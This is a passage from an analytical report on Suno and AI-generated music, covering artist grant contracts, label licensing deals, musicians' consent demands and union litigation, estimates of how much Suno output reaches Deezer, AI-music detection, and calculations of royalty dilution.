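has made that comparison to mean that everybody uses Suno and nobody wants to talk about it. If he is right that musicians avoid the subject, we can learn little about the rest from those who speak publicly.

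Some of Suno's amateur users have defended its training more directly than its executives do. In *Who Owns AI-Generated Music?*, from the newsletter Can't Get Much Higher, one asked whether a rock artist should have to pay a favourite childhood band for its influence. Another thought artists deserved payment only if a company had trained its AI specifically to replicate their style or voice. The comparison with influence has some force, because musicians learn by listening and owe nothing for a style they pick up. But a musician doesn't copy 100 million audio files to learn, or sell the resulting skill to millions of subscribers.

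### The Spark grants

On 25 June 2026 Suno launched Spark, a programme for unsigned adult artists who release music under their own name. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno is paying grants to independent artists* reports that the grants range from thousands to tens of thousands of dollars. Artists also get marketing money, places at writing camps, a free Premier subscription and help from a Suno manager. They keep the commercial rights to their work. In return, they must promote each song on several social media platforms and highlight that they made it with Suno. Suno also encourages them to release the songs on streaming services.

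Critics objected mostly to the contract terms. Under a clause headed "Good Vibes Only", artists agreed never to portray Suno, its staff or its products "in a negative light", even after the programme ended. Suno could also keep using their names and likenesses in its marketing. Houghton called the clause a "permanent gag order" and pointed out that artists could not work with or promote rival AI music companies for 60 days after leaving. Stereogum's *$5.4B AI Music Company Suno Announces Indie Incubator* (2026) also attacked the programme for requiring promotion while banning criticism.

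Suno seems to have responded by rewriting the clause, without any public explanation. Within days, mxdwn quoted terms that barred artists only from disparaging "Spark or its participants" and allowed them to speak honestly about their experience in the programme. This is an improvement, since an artist could now take the money and still criticise how Suno trained its models. The original wording would have made any praise from Spark artists almost worthless as evidence.

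Spark artists must also accept Suno's standard terms of service, which waive users' rights to a jury trial and to take part in class actions against the company. The waiver applies to any musician who signs up for Suno, not only to those in Spark. Independent artists were already pursuing a proposed class action over the use of their recordings in training, and Music Business Worldwide noted that how the waiver affected an artist's ability to join that suit was a separate legal question.

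## What record companies and musicians' organisations want

The record companies and musicians who objected to Suno's training agree that the company should have asked permission first. They disagree about who can give that permission and what a music generator may do once it has it. Universal will license a generator if the songs it produces stay on its service. Warner has licensed Suno and lets paying users take their songs elsewhere. Musicians' organisations tell both companies that a licence from a label doesn't mean the artist has consented. Sony has not settled with Suno or Udio and is betting that a court ruling will set the industry's standard, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*.

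### Universal's walled garden

Universal and Udio announced their settlement on 29 October 2025. According to Universal Music Group (2025), it included licences for recordings and songs, and compensation for Universal, though neither company disclosed the amount. They planned to replace Udio's product in 2026 with a subscription service trained on authorised music, where people could customise, stream and share songs within Udio.

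Udio stopped downloads immediately. Subscribers could no longer put their songs on streaming services or use them in personal content, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Firm Udio Angers Users as Universal Deal Restricts Songs* (2025) reported, and many complained on Reddit that Udio had betrayed them. The company replied, "We know the pain it causes to you", and opened the 48-hour window for saving old songs the following Monday. An Associated Press story, AM 1460 The Answer's *AI song generator Udio offers brief window for downloads*, describes an apparent exodus of paying users. If those users did leave, blocking downloads cost Udio a lot of revenue, which helps to explain why Suno, which depends on subscriptions, campaigned against such a restriction.

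Universal wants to keep AI songs inside the services that generate them because, as Michael Nash objects, exported songs compete with the artist. This argument is strongest when a fan uses AI to turn a singer's hit into a country song, for example. On Spotify, the country version would attract listeners with the singer's name and collect royalties that might have gone to the singer. The argument is weaker for a song made from a general description, because such a song draws on no particular artist. Universal wants to keep those songs inside too, but for them it has to rely on its broader complaint that AI tracks dilute royalties.

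Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, demonstrated the replacement service, Starstruck, in a private webinar with the music company Kobalt on 30 April 2026, according to Water & Music's *A scoop on Udio's upcoming app, Starstruck*. Users will reportedly choose a recording by an artist who has agreed to take part, then make a cover, remix, reimagined version or new track. The rights holders, not the users, will own the results. The service had not launched by early September.

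Even without a download button, people can record a song as it plays, so Udio also plans to use audio fingerprints, which let software recognise songs copied from its platform. This protection will depend on distributors being willing to check for the fingerprints and block matches, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio’s licensed AI music app will be called Starstruck*.

### Warner's licence for Suno

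Warner also accepted a walled garden, but only for Udio. It settled with Udio on 19 November 2025 in a deal covering both recordings and songs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025). Within a week Warner had settled with Suno too, but let downloads continue, with limits. Suno bought Songkick from Warner as part of the deal. It also agreed to shut down its original model and build a new one with the labels on licensed material, Axios reported.

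Robert Kyncl, Warner's chief executive, called the agreement "a victory for the creative community". About two months later Universal's chairman, Lucian Grainge, warned his staff against "validating business models that fail to respect artists' work and creativity", according to Music Business Worldwide. His warning looks very much like a rebuke to Warner.

The new models, v6, came out in September 2026. Jack Brody told Axios that Suno had built v6 from scratch and trained it on licensed Warner music and data from Suno's users. Suno also used what Brody called technical and preference learnings from its earlier models. These could include records of which of two generated versions people tended to keep.

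This is more complicated than the claim Houghton reported, that Suno had used only licensed music. It isn't clear whether the user data includes songs that people made with the older models, which were trained on scraped recordings. If it does, v6 was trained partly on those models' output. Universal and Sony, which are still suing Suno, claim that v6 infringes their copyrights too.

At the launch, Suno was also beginning to add music from BMG and from participating artists at Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore, which helps musicians release recordings without a label. An arrangement like this may be the only practical way for independent musicians to get paid by Suno, which is unlikely to negotiate with each of them individually.

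Believe's part in this is surprising, because in April it had blocked the distribution of music made with Suno. Neither company has publicly explained the change in detail. Suno's promise to retire its older models probably helped, and the money presumably did too. The April block is still important because it showed that a distributor could close one of the routes from Suno to the streaming services without waiting for a court, and that this was a commercial decision the distributor could reverse within five months.

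### What Suno pays, and to whom

Kyncl told Warner's staff that its artists and songwriters would share in the revenue from Suno's more than 2 million paying subscribers, though the terms remain secret. He described this as their first income from people creating music rather than listening to it, and expected more from Spotify, Udio and other companies as they launch similar services.

The two unknowns that matter most to a musician judging the deal are the percentage of revenue that goes to rights holders and how a label divides its part. On annual revenue of $300 million, each percentage point is worth $3 million a year, split among all the rights holders. In streaming, each play identifies a recording, which determines whose share increases. A song generated by Suno doesn't identify any one recording in the same way, because the model was trained on all of them. A label could divide the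 money equally among its recordings, by their popularity on Spotify, or by some measure of their influence on the output, though nobody has yet made such a measure public.

How the money is divided greatly affects what each artist earns. If Suno paid a tenth of that revenue to rights holders, and they divided it equally among a million recordings, each recording would earn $30 a year before the label took its cut. If they divided it by popularity, a few stars would get most of it and a session player on an obscure album would get close to nothing. These figures are only an illustration, but they show why a promise that "artists will share in revenue" means little until somebody publishes the terms.

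Songwriters have a similar question about the settlements. Tiffany Red wrote "Replay" for Zendaya while signed to Universal. In Planet Money's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music*, she asked what percentage she would receive if an AI company had used the song.

### A label's licence and an artist's consent

On 22 June 2026, 31 organisations of artists, songwriters and managers published an open letter to the music industry, *Artists And Songwriters Must Not Be Pressured Into AI Deals* (2026). They wrote that major labels and publishers were telling artists by letter that they would be opted in to AI uses by default. Some artists learned that their work was already part of a licensing agreement, according to The Line of Best Fit's *Global coalition demands consent in music industry AI agreements* (2026). Musicians signing new contracts were finding AI clauses in the standard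 terms. Billboard had reported in April that such clauses were appearing particularly in Germany and France.

The organisations made three demands of every company that enters into an AI music deal:

- It must not opt artists in by default.
- It must not force AI clauses on them.
- Before it uses their music, voices or identities, it must get their informed agreement, pay them fairly and be open about the terms.

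They also want each request for consent to cover a specific purpose and a limited time, and to explain how the artist can withdraw. Withdrawal might only affect the next model, because a company can't simply remove a recording from a model it has already trained.

The organisations argue that a label usually owns the copyright in a recording but not every right an AI company needs. They list moral rights (such as the right to be credited and to object to distortion), performers' neighbouring rights, and image and personality rights. How much these rights protect musicians depends on the country and the contract. Moral rights, for example, are much stronger in France than in the United States, where they barely apply to music. Contracts can transfer some of these rights, which is presumably why the organisations are worried about new clauses.

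The coalition is somewhat less broad than it looks, because 19 of its 31 signatories are the European Music Managers Alliance, which coordinated the letter, and its members. Managers have a financial interest in the outcome, since they generally take a commission on what artists earn. The signatories also ask AI companies to approach artists through their managers where applicable. But the list published by Music Business Worldwide includes large groups of songwriters and performers too, such as The Ivors Academy and the Featured Artists Coalition.

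Three of the organisations are connected to signatories of Say No to Suno: Gubitz's Music Artist Coalition, Lindvall's European Composer and Songwriter Alliance and Merritt's Artist Rights Alliance. This time the organisations signed in their own names. Gubitz's group had begun questioning the labels' deals much earlier. The day after Universal settled with Udio, it asked how artists would consent and what share of the money they would receive. The Artist Rights Alliance had welcomed the same settlement as a step towards a "legitimate AI marketplace", but said that licensing had to be open to all creators, not only large copyright holders.

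A spokesperson for IFPI, the record companies' international trade body, replied that its members were leading the fight to protect artists. The spokesperson said they had sued infringers, pushed for legislation and developed licences that return revenue to artists and songwriters. This is true, but it does not address the complaint about default opt-ins.

Complete Music Update (2026) summed up the dispute by saying that musicians want from the labels what the labels want from AI companies. Annabella Coldrick, who runs the UK's Music Managers Forum, said the organisations were asking for "the same courtesy". The comparison is effective because a label looks inconsistent when it treats an artist's silence as permission but won't let Suno treat the label's silence that way. A label could reply that it owns the copyright and Suno doesn't, and that asking every performer on every old recording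 would take years. That would be a reasonable defence of licensing the recordings, but a poor one for licensing voices and likenesses.

The labels do offer artists some choice. Universal lets them opt in or out of AI training, according to Planet Money, and Warner's artists can decide whether Suno's users may use their names and voices. The musicians' organisations want such choices to be standard, with artists excluded unless they opt in.

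United Musicians and Allied Workers (UMAW) objects to training without consent, but better licences alone wouldn't meet its demands. It also wants streaming services to refuse fully AI-generated tracks, and Congress to require those services to make direct payments to human recording artists only.

### The musicians' union takes the labels to court

The American Federation of Musicians, a union for instrumental musicians in the United States and Canada, sued Universal and Warner on 5 June 2026. It claims the labels broke a union contract, the Sound Recording Labor Agreement, by licensing recordings to AI companies without paying or crediting the musicians who played on them. Warner licensed recordings to both Suno and Udio, and Universal only to Udio. Neither AI company is a defendant, and the union is not suing for copyright infringement. In July the union dropped Warner's parent company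 from the suit and instead named two of its labels, Warner Records and Atlantic.

The case depends on Article 21(a) of the contract, which covers a "new use" of a recording. According to the American Federation of Musicians' *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026), a label that uses a recording for a purpose outside the contract must pay the musicians what they would have earned under the union agreement for that purpose. For a recording used in a film, for instance, the union's film agreement sets the rate. The rule applies to recordings made under the union's contracts since January 1954. The label must also tell the union which recording it has licensed, who played on it, who will use it and for what.

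The union says that AI training is plainly a new use, and that the labels have paid the musicians nothing and haven't identified a single recording. It wants damages and a declaration that the labels broke the contract. It isn't asking the court to cancel the licences or to give musicians a veto over new ones.

Universal replied that Article 21(a) sets no rate itself and only applies the rate from another union agreement. Its lawyers wrote that no union agreement covers AI, so there is no rate to apply, and a payment based on an agreement that doesn't exist "is no payment at all". The union's lawyer, Eyad Asad, had already conceded at a hearing on 21 July that the contract sets no rate for AI. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG asks court to dismiss US musicians’ union lawsuit* reports that Judge Edgardo Ramos questioned both sides. He asked Universal why it shouldn't pay the musicians when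 it was presumably benefiting from the licences. He also compared the dispute to sampling in rap, which the industry eventually settled by negotiation, and asked why this was any different. Universal's lawyer agreed that the company wasn't claiming musicians were entitled to nothing, only that the two sides had to negotiate the amount.

On 4 September the union answered that the clause has more than one plausible reading, which it says is enough for the case to continue at this stage. It also suggested that the court could use the contract's existing rate for sampling, meaning the encoding of part of a recording into a computer for playback in another song. That rate is a poor fit, since a music generator doesn't normally play back pieces of the recordings it learned from. The union's argument about notice is better. A label can tell the union which recordings it has licensed without knowing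 what they are worth, and the labels' reading would let a company escape the duty to give notice by never reporting anything, as the union argued in the filing described in Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians' union files opposition to Universal and Warner motions to dismiss*. Winning on that point alone would give the musicians a list of what the labels licensed.

The union also quotes the lawsuits that Universal and Warner brought against Suno and Udio in 2024, in which the labels complained that a mass of machine-made music would "substantially dilute the royalty pools". The union says the labels are now helping the same companies to dilute them. This criticism fits Warner better than Universal, because Universal's settlement stopped people from downloading songs from Udio. In its complaint, the union repeats the labels' old allegation that Udio's users can market their songs on Spotify,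 without mentioning that downloads have ended.

Warner accused the union of trying to put "a judicial thumb on the negotiation scales", because the two sides were already bargaining over a new contract. Ramos paused the exchange of evidence and encouraged them to keep talking. The last briefs on the labels' motions to dismiss were due on 11 September, and he does not appear to have ruled since.

On 20 October the union launched Human Made, Human Paid, a public campaign for consent, credit and compensation. Its supporters include the jazz musicians Ron Carter and Samara Joy. The campaign goes further than the lawsuit, because the union wants the new contract to let musicians approve or refuse the use of their recordings in AI training, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *‘Human Made, Human Paid’*. Talks with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records were due to resume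 on 3 November, and neither side seems to have announced a deal.

The labels will soon have to think about singers as well. The labels' agreement with SAG-AFTRA, the union that represents singers, includes protections against AI and runs until 31 December 2026. Neither union contract would do much for a musician who records at home and releases the music through a distributor.

### Which objections a licence removes

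The signatories of Say No to Suno side with Universal on walled gardens and with the musicians' organisations on consent. A licence does most to address their complaint that Suno took music without permission. Warner, as the copyright owner, now permits Suno to train on its recordings, and Suno is extending this arrangement to BMG and Believe. But these agreements can't cover other people's recordings used in the older models, and they don't show that Warner's artists agreed.

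The complaint that Suno paid nothing has become a dispute, now mostly between musicians and labels, over who receives the payment. The use of musicians' personal identity is a separate issue. The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026) argues that "a copyright license is not a license of personal identity", and Lowery's lawsuit against Suno is based on the same idea.

A licence alone does not address dilution or fraud, and it could make dilution worse, because a distributor such as Believe has less reason to keep Suno tracks off streaming services once it becomes Suno's partner. Universal's terms avoid this as long as they keep tracks from leaving the AI platform, whereas Warner's let paying users take tracks off it.

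Warner's terms also give it income from Suno, which would help offset any royalties it loses to Suno tracks. Independent musicians without a licence would lose royalties in the same way but receive no income from Suno, so the spread of licensing could leave most of the February signatories worse off than the labels that used to be on their side. How much they could lose depends on how many Suno tracks reach streaming services and find listeners there.

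## How many of the 7 million daily tracks reach streaming services

Only about one in a hundred songs made on Suno seems to reach a streaming service. This estimate compares the 7 million songs a day cited in a Suno investor presentation with the number of fully AI-generated tracks delivered each day to Deezer, a French streaming service. Neither number measures exactly the right thing, but a cruder check using the total volume of new music gives a similar answer.

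### Where the 7 million comes from

Billboard published the figure of 7 million songs a day in November 2025, after obtaining a pitch deck Suno had prepared for investors in its $250 million funding round. *Music's AI Mess*, an MBI Deep Dives newsletter, reproduces the paragraph in which Billboard attributes "some 7 million songs produced on the platform daily" to the documents "and additional sources".

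A song therefore counts as soon as the software has made it, even if the user then deletes it. Since each click produces two versions, 7 million songs may represent only 3.5 million clicks. Users spend about 20 minutes per session, according to Blunt Magazine's *Suno Users Create 7 Million Songs Per Day*, and a song takes seconds to generate, so one session can produce many discarded drafts.

Some reports confused generating songs with uploading them. An EDM.com article has the headline *Suno's AI Music Uploads Surpass Spotify's Entire Catalog Every Two Weeks*, although its text describes songs that users generate. These songs can't all have been uploaded to streaming services, because Suno's users were making about 66 times as many tracks a day as the services received in 2025. The data company Luminate counted an average of 106,000 new tracks a day arriving at the services that year, according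 to Unchained Music's *Suno Hits $300 Million in Revenue and 2 Million Subscribers*.

The comparison with Spotify comes from the deck. The arithmetic is right, since 7 million songs a day for 14 days is 98 million, and Spotify has about 100 million. But this doesn't independently confirm the 7 million, because someone may have calculated one number from the other. The deck also compares every draft on Suno with recordings that somebody chose to release.

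Suno doesn't seem to have published a newer figure. On a Billboard podcast with Shulman recorded around the start of February 2026, the host still used the deck's figure of 7 million. That figure was probably out of date by the time the signatories used it later that month, because the deck put Suno's subscribers at 1 million and Shulman was about to announce 2 million.

### What Deezer receives

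Deezer began counting fully AI-generated tracks in January 2025, when about 10,000 arrived each day. The number had tripled by September, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer* (2025), and in November Deezer (2025) reported more than 50,000 in a regulatory filing. The count for January 2026 comes from Music Business Worldwide's *Deezer* (2026), and the later counts come from Deezer's press releases *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) and *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). The first two percentages in the table are from The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). Dividing each count by its percentage gives Deezer's total intake, and subtracting the AI tracks from that total gives the last column.

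| Month | Fully AI-generated tracks a day | Share of all new tracks | Other new tracks a day (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | about 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | about 90,000 |

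The number of new tracks that Deezer's software flagged as AI-generated grew ninefold in a year and a half. The number of other new tracks hardly changed, so the flagged tracks accounted for almost all the growth in new music on the service.

Suno began limiting downloads on 3 September 2026, and Deezer does not appear to have published a count that clearly covers the period since. In October, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) again gave "nearly 90,000" tracks a day. This is probably the summer figure, because the press release's running total stops in August.

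That running total is hard to reconcile with the daily counts. Deezer had detected more than 42 million AI tracks since January 2025, 13.4 million of them in 2025. The remaining 28.6 million average about 118,000 a day over the first eight months of 2026, well above any daily count in the table. Deezer may have found older AI tracks already in its catalogue as its software improved, but this is a guess.

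### The share that reaches Deezer

Deezer's 60,000 tracks a day in January 2026 were about 0.9% of 7 million, and the 90,000 in June were about 1.3%. The November 2025 count, the closest in time to the pitch deck, gives 0.7%. If every track in the unexplained running total was a new upload, the share for 2026 would be about 1.7%.

These percentages are a rough upper limit on the part of Suno's output that reaches Deezer, because Deezer also counts tracks from Udio, Riffusion and other generators. Suno probably accounts for most of them. In April, Music Business Worldwide's *Believe and TuneCore are blocking distribution of Generative AI tracks* reported that a review of 1,551 recordings had found that Suno made over 90% of the most popular AI tracks on streaming services. But according to the website AI Musicpreneur, the recordings were submissions to a set of music charts, and the 90% referred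 to the 828 artists who submitted them. These artists are not a random sample of uploaders, since someone who makes thousands of tracks for bots to play has little reason to enter a chart. If 90% did apply to Deezer's uploads, Deezer would have received 81,000 Suno tracks a day in June, or 1.2% of 7 million. Deezer could replace this estimate with an actual count, because its software can identify which model made a track.

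The true share could be higher if Deezer misses many AI tracks, or if users send tracks only to other services. However, in September 2025 Music Business Worldwide noted that Deezer's implied intake of 107,000 tracks a day was close to Luminate's industry-wide figure of about 99,000. Deezer therefore seems to receive most new releases. Still, fraudsters have a reason to avoid Deezer, because it looks for AI tracks and withholds royalties on fraudulent streams. Deezer's count also excludes songs that people post directly to YouTube or SoundCloud.

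AI tracks also circulate on services other than Deezer. More than 53,000 people joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, and about 57% of them already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, according to Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*. A single track was enough to be counted, though, and these listeners may not have known it was AI-generated.

Other errors would make the share too high. If someone releases the same Suno song under three titles, Deezer may count three tracks. Suno's output has also probably grown since November 2025, which would lower every percentage for 2026.

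The cruder check doesn't depend on detecting AI tracks. Even if Suno had produced all 106,000 new tracks a day in Luminate's 2025 average, they would have been only 1.5% of 7 million. Deezer received roughly 180,000 tracks a day in June 2026, human and AI together, which is 2.6% of 7 million. So unless Suno's output has fallen a lot, at least 97% of it doesn't reach Deezer, however many AI tracks the detection software misses.

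Shulman is therefore right that most Suno songs never get a commercial release, and the signatories' figure of 7 million is far more than the services receive. But 1.3% of 7 million is still about as many tracks as everyone else sends to Deezer. The signatories could have made their point about flooding with Deezer's count alone, although the tracks in that count attract only 1–3% of its streams.

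### Why the services' counts can't be added

If Spotify and Apple Music published counts like Deezer's, adding the three together would count many AI tracks more than once, because the same recording usually goes to all three services. For example, 1,000 Suno songs sent to all three would add 3,000 to the total.

An accurate total would require matching recordings across services, most easily by their ISRCs, the codes that identify individual recordings and that Luminate counts. The services would also have to count the same thing. Spotify, for example, has announced that it removed more than 75 million spam tracks, but that figure counts deleted tracks, and not all of them were made with AI.

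### How Deezer detects AI music

A typical music generator has one part that composes the song in a compressed form and another, the decoder, that turns that into sound. Decoders leave small regular traces in the audio that people usually can't hear. Deezer's software detects AI music by looking for these traces, not by how human the music sounds, which is hard to judge by ear. In a survey that Deezer commissioned, 97% of people failed a listening test with two AI songs and one real one.

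Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025), in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, tested this approach at Deezer's research division. They passed each of 25,000 real recordings through nine decoder settings, making copies with the same music but with a decoder's traces in the sound. They then trained a model to tell the copies from the originals. Because the music was identical, the model couldn't rely on differences such as the real collection containing more classical music. It was right 99.8% of the time, using snippets less than a second long.

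The researchers then altered the audio in ways that any user could. When they shifted the pitch by up to two semitones, the model recognised only 1–3% of the copies from two of the four decoder families. Background noise and heavy compression also caused it to miss many copies. It still classified over 99% of the real recordings correctly, which suggests that it classifies a track as real whenever it finds no familiar traces. It also failed almost completely on decoder families missing from its training. Retraining could fix each problem, but the researchers warned that "there will always be an unseen manipulation or generation method".

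A detector like this is more likely to undercount AI tracks than overcount them. Its weakness with new decoders will make it harder to judge the effect of Suno's download limits, because Suno released v6 six days after the limits began. If Deezer's next count is lower, people may be uploading fewer AI tracks, or the software may be missing tracks from the new models. Deezer says its current tool is better at recognising generators it hasn't trained on, and it can add new ones once it has examples.

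Deezer says that tool is 99.8% accurate, missing about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flagging fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. At June's volumes, that would mean about 180 missed tracks and fewer than ten false alarms a day, far too few to affect the estimate. The number of other tracks in the table also stayed steady, which is mild evidence that the tool isn't missing much, because a fast-growing amount of undetected AI music should have raised that number unless human musicians were releasing less.

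Independent researchers have tested similar detectors, but apparently not the system Deezer runs on its uploads. *The AI music arms race* compared several detectors, including a commercial one, on 30,000 tracks, including 20,000 from Suno and Udio users. Even a change as simple as resampling the audio could affect the detectors' performance, according to the summary in *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (2026). *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 detectors, one of them based on a method Deezer has published, on more than 361,000 tracks. Some tracks were compressed, pitch-shifted or deliberately disguised, and the researchers found vulnerabilities as well as strengths.

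Companies' accuracy figures are also hard to compare. *ArtifactBench* (2026) notes that published scores come from tests with different training data and audio lengths, so they depend partly on the test, not only the detector. A high accuracy rate can also still mean many errors. Believe, which used detection to block Suno tracks in April, calls its technology "99% reliable". If that meant wrongly flagging one human track in a hundred, a service with Deezer's intake would mislabel about 900 a day.

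Deezer's counts cover only fully AI-generated tracks, so they may also miss songs made partly with AI, such as one with a human singer over a Suno arrangement. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters in November that such tracks remain harder to detect, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand* (2026).

Watermarks could make Suno's tracks much easier to count. In August, Shulman promised that Suno would soon add audio watermarks designed to survive tampering. Suno's new terms also let it mark whether a user obtained a song through a permitted download, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*. Distributors and streaming services could count Suno's new tracks directly if Suno gave them a way to read these marks, though Afchar and colleagues caution that watermarking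 is far from flawless.

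## Whether AI tracks lower artists' royalties

AI tracks lower human artists' royalties, but the available figures suggest that the loss so far is small, at less than half a percent on Deezer. Unplayed tracks earn nothing from a pro rata pool, so the loss depends on how many streams AI tracks attract and how many of those streams the service counts toward royalties.

### The loss on Deezer's figures

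Two of Deezer's figures give an estimate of how much artists lose. AI tracks account for 1–3% of its streams, and Deezer judged up to 85% of those streams fraudulent in 2025 and paid nothing for the fraudulent ones, as Wendel reported.

At the top of that range, 30 of every 1,000 streams go to AI tracks and 970 to human artists. If Deezer counted them all, the AI tracks would take 3% of the pool, and human artists would earn 3% less than if those tracks didn't exist. If Deezer removes 85% of the AI streams, 4.5 remain out of 974.5, and the loss falls to about 0.46%. At the bottom of the range, 10 of every 1,000 streams go to AI tracks, and the loss is 1% if Deezer counts them all, or 0.15% if it removes 85% of them (1.5 out of 991.5).

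A singer who would otherwise earn $2,000 a month therefore loses $60 in the worst of these cases. With fraud removed, the loss is between $3 and $9.

The same calculation works for any service:

loss = AI share × (1 − part removed) ÷ (1 − AI share × part removed)

| AI tracks' share of all streams | Loss if the service removes none | Loss if it removes half | Loss if it removes 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
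| 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| 3% | 3% | 1.5% | 0.46% |
| 10% | 10% | 5.3% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 20% | 11.1% | 3.6% |

The last two rows are hypothetical, since no major service has reported AI listening on that scale.

These results rest on the assumption that AI tracks neither attract subscribers nor drive them away, so the royalty pool stays the same size. They also rest on the assumptions that the 1–3% includes the fraudulent streams and that the 85%, a maximum for 2025, still applies in 2026. The calculation doesn't account for fraud on human artists' tracks. Removing those streams too would make the AI tracks' share slightly larger.

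Deezer also departs from pure pro rata payment. Under a system it introduced with Universal in 2023, it gives double weight to artists with at least 1,000 streams a month from at least 500 listeners, and extra weight to songs that people actively look for. Most AI tracks probably don't get the double weight. If every human stream counted double and no AI stream did, the loss would fall from 0.46% to 0.23%.

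The calculation gives the total loss, which averages less than half a percent across all artists. If people play AI tracks instead of certain artists' songs, the loss falls only on those artists, and they lose more than the average. SZA complained about this in an interview quoted by Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*. She asked why she was hearing AI covers of Olivia Dean's songs when Dean's own music had only just come out, and said of Dean, "She can't even collect the streams."

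### Universal's evidence

Some of the best evidence that dilution is small comes from Universal, which is suing Suno. On an earnings call on 5 March 2026, Michael Nash presented figures for the ten leading AI acts of 2025, as identified by Billboard and Luminate. The most popular ranked 7,049th among artists worldwide and the least popular 92,141st, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge talks AI strategy, Downtown, D2C, superfans, and more* (2026). In the United States, the ten together had less than 0.015% of the streams that went to the top 50,000 artists.

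This shows that AI music had produced no stars on the scale of human ones, but it's a weak test of whether AI tracks dilute artists' royalties. The signatories of Say No to Suno fear a flood of tracks, and a million obscure tracks with a few hundred plays each would take far more from the royalty pool than ten minor successes. The figures also leave out acts that hid their use of AI, and a full-year total understates the popularity of acts that caught on late in 2025.

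Nash's more useful figure was for "organic" listening to AI music, meaning plays by real people, which he put at less than 0.5% of the total, "based on the best available data". He had just cited Deezer's 85% fraud figure, and the remaining 15% of Deezer's maximum of 3% is 0.45%. He may therefore have calculated his number from Deezer's, in which case it isn't independent confirmation.

In August, Apple disclosed that fully AI-generated music made up more than a third of the tracks it received each month but less than 0.5% of listening (Alston, 2026, *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*). If Apple recognises most AI tracks, they can't account for much more than 0.5% of its royalty pool, even if it pays for every AI stream.

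In April, Nash blamed a slight fall in Universal's market share on a light release schedule, not AI. He pointed out that in 2025, when tens of thousands of AI tracks were arriving every day, Universal had its highest share of the recorded music market since 2013. He called this "empirical disproof" of the idea that AI dilution was behind any problem with the company's share, according to Ingham's *On… Universal, Spotify, Virgin, and the ‘leakage’ causing analyst discomfort*.

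Calling the figure a "disproof" is too strong. Universal could have gained more from a rival's weak year than it lost to AI tracks, and a loss of half a percent would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary effects of hit albums. The figure does rule out a large loss for Universal in 2025, unless an equally large gain offset it.

The company's later results support the same conclusion. Its revenue rose 12.3% in the third quarter of 2026, with much of the increase coming from subscriptions and physical sales, according to dpa-AFX's *Universal Music Group Q3 Revenue Rises 12.3%; Adjusted EBITDA Grows 9%* (2026). Universal Music Group (2026) reported that subscription growth had accelerated. Part of the revenue increase presumably came from Downtown, a music services company that Universal bought in February, so subscription growth is better evidence than total revenue. It suggests that people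 aren't abandoning streaming for AI generators in large numbers.

Universal had reason to reassure investors on these calls because its share price was low and, as Lucian Grainge said in March, many investors saw only risk in AI. It has the opposite incentive in court, where lawyers have used its statements about dilution.

### Who pays for Universal's protection

Universal's experience may not be a good guide for independent musicians, because its contracts with streaming services protect it from dilution. Nash said under these contracts "pure AI-generated content is removed from the calculation" of Universal's share of streams. In his New Year memo to staff, published in Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge talks AI music, superfans in 2026 memo* (2026), Grainge described clauses that keep AI "slop" out of the royalty pools of Universal's artists and songwriters.

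Nash says that Universal sees no sign of material dilution, but that may be partly because its clauses work. An artist without such a clause could lose money even if Universal did not.

Who covers the difference depends on terms that neither Universal nor the services have published. Suppose that a month's pool is $1,000,000 and listeners play 100 million genuine streams, of which Universal has 30 million, other human artists 67 million and AI tracks 3 million. Without the AI tracks, Universal would have 30 of 97 million streams and receive $309,278. A clause that removes AI tracks from its calculation guarantees it that amount. The money to restore Universal's share could come from three places:

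| Arrangement | Universal | Other human artists | AI uploaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI streams | $309,278 | $690,722 | $0 |
| AI streams, no clause | $300,000 | $670,000 | $30,000 |
| Clause, and the service pays the extra | $309,278 | $670,000 | $30,000 |
| Clause, and AI uploaders pay | $309,278 | $670,000 | $20,722 |
| Clause, and everyone else in the pool pays | $309,278 | $661,120 | $29,602 |

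If the service or the AI uploaders pay for Universal's protection, other artists lose 3%, the same as they would without it. If the money comes from the rest of the pool, they lose 4.3%. That loss grows as more labels obtain the same clause. If protected labels held 70 million of the 97 million human streams, and everyone else paid, the unprotected artists would lose 10%.

That last case is deliberately severe. With 85% of the AI streams removed as fraudulent, even those unprotected artists would lose only about 1.6%. Some independent artists may also be protected by a label or distributor that negotiated for them. But the arithmetic supports Complete Music Update's concern that dilution would fall mostly on small rights holders, and Universal's accounts can't show whether this is happening. The services could settle the question by publishing how they calculate unprotected artists' shares.

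A service can avoid the problem by excluding AI tracks from everyone's royalty calculation. Independent musicians then get the same protection as Universal without having to negotiate for it.

### How the loss could be larger

A service that misses more of the fraudulent streams than Deezer does will pay for more of them. If such a service had Deezer's maximum share of AI listening and removed only half of those streams, the loss would be 1.5%, more than three times Deezer's. Spotify, the largest subscription service, does not appear to have published AI tracks' share of its streams, so outsiders cannot calculate its loss.

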